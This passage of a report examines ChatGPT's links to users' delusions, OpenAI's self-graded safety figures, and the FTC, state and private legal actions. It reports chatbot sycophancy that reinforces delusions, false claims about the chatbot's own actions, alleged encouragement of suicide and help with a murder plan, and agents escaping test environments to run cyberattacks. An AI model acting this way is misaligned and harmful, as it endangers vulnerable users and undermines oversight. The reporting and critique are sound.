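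Wired found at least seven FTC complaints of severe psychological harm over 34 months, while OpenAI's estimate implies that 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week. Even if nine in ten of those were false alarms, 56,000 would remain. Complaint counts therefore can't show how many people talk to ChatGPT during a crisis.

The 560,000 figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill anyway, and some may have received a sensible reply and called a doctor. The estimate also leaves people out, because OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania. The user with the fake job offers probably would not have been counted, and perhaps the Florida user wouldn't have been either. Multiplying the figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many different weeks.

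The seven complaints are no better as a count of harm, because they are unverified and came only from people who chose to write to the FTC. Counting the people ChatGPT has harmed would require knowing how they would have fared without it. The closest practical substitute is probably to compare how often new episodes of psychosis occur in heavy users and in similar people who don't use chatbots. Neither OpenAI's traffic data nor the FTC's database contains that comparison.

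ChatGPT's audience has since grown to more than a billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Applying the October 2025 rate of 0.07% to a billion people gives 700,000, but this is only an illustration because both the models and their users have changed.

### How OpenAI graded GPT-5

OpenAI's main claim was that the October update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. For psychosis, mania and related problems, it estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI did not give the rate of unsatisfactory replies before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many unsatisfactory replies.

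The most striking figure came from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, in which the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August model to 92% for the updated one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that language models graded the replies and that the test was built around cases its existing models were handling badly. The August model was therefore bound to score low, and almost any change would have looked like progress. OpenAI did say these error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

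Clinicians who reviewed 677 replies from difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI found a smaller improvement. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI had already said that the original GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The two figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined with confidence. If both applied to the same conversations, bad replies would have fallen from 100 under GPT-4o to at most 75 under the first GPT-5, and to 61 after the October update. The update itself would then have reduced bad replies by less than a fifth, whereas in the automated test, failures fell by about nine tenths.

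The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% mostly measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guides. A good psychiatrist might reject some of the replies that passed.

The improvement may still have been real, but OpenAI wrote the definitions, picked the conversations, trained the model and published the results, and outsiders had little to check. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, was frustrated that a later addendum for GPT-5.1 reported results on the same internal benchmark with "vanishingly little detail" about what it tests beyond category names such as "mental health".

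### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company had already withdrawn the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying users who missed its warmth. OpenAI said that newer models offered the same qualities, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users had not regained access to the model, so this figure understates its popularity among people who could select it.

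OpenAI did not mention delusions in the announcement or give safety as a reason. It promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", which was closer to what GPT-4o's admirers had asked for than to what the Florida user wanted from the FTC.

Many of those admirers were angry anyway, TechRadar reported. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o remained available through the company's API, which developers use to build their own products. Anyone using the model that way would not have had ChatGPT's router or break reminders.

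OpenAI removed the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on the same day for most users. The model behind the October figures had lasted a little over four months, so those figures soon applied to a product few people could use.

### Later safeguards and outside tests

OpenAI introduced two safeguards in May 2026. One is optional and, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult name another adult as a contact, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and may send the contact a short alert that includes none of the conversation.

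The feature does not cover delusions, and in its present form it would suit them badly because users have to set it up in advance and can remove the contact at any time. The Virginia user, who believed that the people closest to them had betrayed them, might well have removed the contact. Even for its intended purpose, the feature is hard to find, and Chatterjee (2026) warned in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis.

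The other safeguard addresses warning signs spread over several chats. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, again on its own tests. The work covers self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as possible next areas, but not delusions.

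Results from outside tests are mixed. Moore and colleagues found far less delusion-linked behavior in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o, which is good evidence of progress. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts, but that share fell by about four percentage points for every 100 earlier messages. OpenAI had claimed in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, but that claim concerned self-harm and suicide. A model can refuse dangerous instructions and still reinforce a delusion.

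The test is itself tied to OpenAI because GPT-5.1 scored the replies. It also used models through the API, so it could not show whether ChatGPT's router, reminders or alerts work. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the child safety group Common Sense Media tested a finished product, ChatGPT for Teens, and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas. Those results provide little evidence about adults with delusions.

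OpenAI made outside checks somewhat easier in September 2026 by releasing MentalHealthBench, an open test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The test covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6 models, which Moore and colleagues had not tested.

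## What regulators and courts did

OpenAI chose which of its figures to publish. The FTC can demand the rest and, if it proves a violation, seek an order requiring the company to change ChatGPT. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue. By late 2026 all of them had acted, but their actions had produced only demands for information and allegations, not findings about delusions.

### What the FTC would have to show

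Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, with separate tests for unfairness and deception. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said something, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

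The Pennsylvania complaint fits this test fairly well, because the user reported waiting for files and help that ChatGPT had falsely promised. OpenAI could reply that the company isn't making a promise when its chatbot makes an error, and that it warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. That defense seems weaker for statements about the service itself, because a customer has few other ways to check whether the chatbot has contacted anyone.

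False reassurance about the outside world is harder to challenge as deceptive. The Virginia user's belief in a murder plot was plainly material, but the FTC would have to argue that a reasonable consumer would believe a chatbot on such a matter. When a company aims a practice at a vulnerable group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. That rule may not help the FTC here, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT to nearly everyone.

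The Florida user complained about missing warnings. Leaving out a warning is usually deceptive only if that makes something else the company said or implied misleading, so the FTC would look for claims that ChatGPT was safe. If it found none, it would probably have to argue that the omission was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

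Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, risks to health and safety can count as substantial injury, but emotional impact ordinarily does not. A psychiatric admission would probably qualify, but the Florida user's distress at learning that the experience was synthetic might not. The case for unfairness is stronger because the user could not easily have avoided a risk that nobody had mentioned. Showing that the injury outweighs the benefits would be harder, since hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful. But the FTC could weigh a narrower practice, such as training on thumbs-up ratings without testing for sycophancy, which has much smaller benefits than ChatGPT as a whole.

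The words "likely to cause" also let the FTC act on a risk without proving what made a particular complainant ill. It would still need good evidence of the risk, and the dispute over cause would come up there.

Complainants are less likely to get money than an order requiring warnings or changes to the product, which is closer to what the Florida user requested. The FTC does not settle individual disputes, it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to obtain refunds.

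### The 2025 study

On 11 September 2025, a month before Wired's report, the FTC took its first public step by opening a 6(b) study about children. Such a study compels companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop characters, test for harm before and after release, tell users and parents about risks, and use personal information from conversations (FTC, 2025).

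The complainants whose ages Gizmodo printed were all adults, so the study was not designed around people like them, but some of its questions would still apply to them. The FTC asked how companies monitor "negative impacts" in general, and how they mitigate them "particularly", but not only, for children, so a full answer from OpenAI would have to mention its work on delusions. The study also concerned chatbots "when acting as companions", which fits the Florida user's case better than that of the Pennsylvania user, who was relying on ChatGPT to save files.

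The FTC's commissioners approved the study 3–0. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and left a long record of conversations with ChatGPT but no note. It then discusses chatbots' sexual conversations with minors. It does not mention delusions, although the FTC had received the Utah mother's complaint that March. Meador wrote that chatbots are "products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law, and that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later inquiries found violations.

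Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It announced no date for the chatbot study, and *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) mentions no findings from it.

### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that their AI agents, programs that perform tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

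On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. A person familiar with the matter told Curi that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC is asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The same person said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would not comment further.

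The reported subjects of the investigation do not include psychological harm. It could still come up, because documents on safeguards might cover how ChatGPT handles users in crisis, and the FTC would look in marketing materials for the safety claims that a deception case needs. But the coverage connects the investigation with the escaped agents, and any claim that the complaints about delusions prompted it would be a guess.

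### The states' letter and lawsuits

State attorneys general (2025) addressed delusions more directly. On 9 December 2025, they wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" were endangering the public and might violate state laws. They relied mostly on press reports, and their examples included adults hospitalized for psychosis and a 56-year-old Connecticut man involved in a murder-suicide with his mother. They also wrote that these outputs had harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities", which clinical evidence has not established.

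In their letter, the attorneys general asked for a permanent warning on the screen where users type, recalls of models that companies can't make safe, a public log of incidents, and direct notice to users who had been exposed to harmful outputs. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these steps. The letter created no new legal duties, but five of the attorneys general who signed it, those of Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia, later sued OpenAI.

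In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That month, a coalition of state attorneys general was also asking OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

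Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its harmful products were safe. The alleged harms include encouraging paranoia and delusions, helping with violence and suicide, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged.

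Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable, as Levy reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Several FTC complainants made similar claims. This remains an allegation, and the eight suits are not independent support for it, because the states share lawyers and the filings contain long identical passages.

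The states had practical reasons to file separately. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said her state's consumer law lets her act for all Iowans ChatGPT had hurt, and that her Nebraska counterpart wanted a Nebraska jury to judge the harm to Nebraskans. Nine state courts, including Florida's, may now consider many of the same claims, and they could reach different conclusions.

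OpenAI's reply was mainly about teenagers and did not answer Iowa's claim about paranoia in any detail. It described the company's protections for users under 18 and said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The average can be that low even if a few people spend whole nights on it, and those users matter most here. For users in general, OpenAI pointed to break reminders and its work with outside experts. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Levy that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

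### Private suits about delusions

Several people who say ChatGPT made them delusional have sued on their own behalf. On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven cases in California, some for the families of people who had died by suicide and some for survivors of alleged delusional disorders. The survivors reported involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025). The phrase “AI delusional disorder” comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers and is not a diagnosis.

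The case of Allan Brooks, a survivor whom ChatGPT persuaded that the fate of the world depended on him, is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco under the California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. Reports differ on whether the proceeding began with 12 or 13 cases. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

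In coordinated cases, one judge oversees the exchange of evidence and the shared legal questions, but coordination is not a ruling on whether the claims are true. In August 2026 the court was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

A second case may bring the dispute over cause before a court. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a California man with bipolar disorder alleges he told ChatGPT about his intense delusions, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes what may be the same suit.

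His existing illness does not defeat the claim. California courts generally ask whether a product was a substantial factor in the harm, and it need not have been the only cause. But he would normally lose if the same harm would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI will probably argue that it would have, and the chat logs alone won't settle the question.

The claims have also begun to include harm to people other than the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him.

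### What evidence each route can reach

| Route | Evidence it can obtain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint to the FTC | A user's or relative's account, sometimes with dates and screenshots | Nobody has to verify it |
| 6(b) study | Company-wide tests, policies and monitoring data | No specific law enforcement purpose, and in this case a focus on children |
| Civil investigative demand | Internal documents and executives' testimony | Mostly confidential unless a lawsuit follows |
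| State lawsuit | Internal documents, testimony and expert evidence | May never examine one person's illness closely |
| Private lawsuit | Full chat logs, medical records and internal documents | Few cases, and a settlement can keep the evidence private |

Private lawsuits look most useful for finding out what happened to a particular person. A plaintiff who claims a psychiatric injury puts their medical history in dispute, so OpenAI can ask for those records, and the plaintiff can ask for OpenAI's logs and internal warnings. In Brooks's case, OpenAI's records might show whether the company was running the safety tools that later flagged ChatGPT's messages to him, and whether anyone saw the results.

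The lawsuits are weak evidence of how common such harm is, because lawyers tend to choose strong cases. The FTC and the states are better placed to find out, since they could demand the error rates behind OpenAI's weekly estimates, or the share of unsatisfactory replies before and after the October 2025 update. The reported demands on safeguards may be broad enough to include these figures.

### Gaps in the law and the case against filling them broadly

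Recent chatbot laws largely do not cover delusional crises in adults. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and adds protections for minors. The protocol might not cover someone who believes killers are outside the house but has no thoughts of self-harm. The state attorneys general also cited online-safety laws in Maryland and Vermont, but those protect children.

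California's SB 53, an incident-reporting law also from 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even hundreds of cases of psychosis would not normally count, because each would be a separate incident.

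Older laws apply more broadly. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). If courts accept that theory, a similar rule elsewhere could cover the Utah mother's report that ChatGPT was telling her son to stop his medication, without requiring proof that the chatbot had caused his delusions.

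General laws on deception, defective products and medical licensing may already cover the worst conduct, which is one reason to be wary of broad new rules. Another is that the problem is hard to define. The attorneys general defined a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human, so a wrong train time would qualify. Sycophancy alone was so common in the harmed users' chat logs that people notified of each instance would soon stop reading the notices.

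Broad duties could also hurt people they are meant to protect. Companies would have to monitor intimate conversations to detect delusions, and they would wrongly flag many users who are well. A compulsory recall might have stopped GPT-4o from validating some users' fears, but the free user in rehabilitation reported becoming ill when OpenAI withdrew it. Rules about what a chatbot may say also raise free speech questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case over a 14-year-old's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts may disagree.

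Altman has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird replied that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Altman is right that no rule will prevent every harm, but that doesn't mean OpenAI should decide alone which harms are acceptable. The unfairness test exists partly to weigh harms against benefits.

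Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, argued that waiting also has a downside. He told reporters that Congress had more than 150 AI bills before it and that most had not had even a committee vote. This is a better argument for enforcing existing state laws, as the October suits try to do, than for passing broad new ones.
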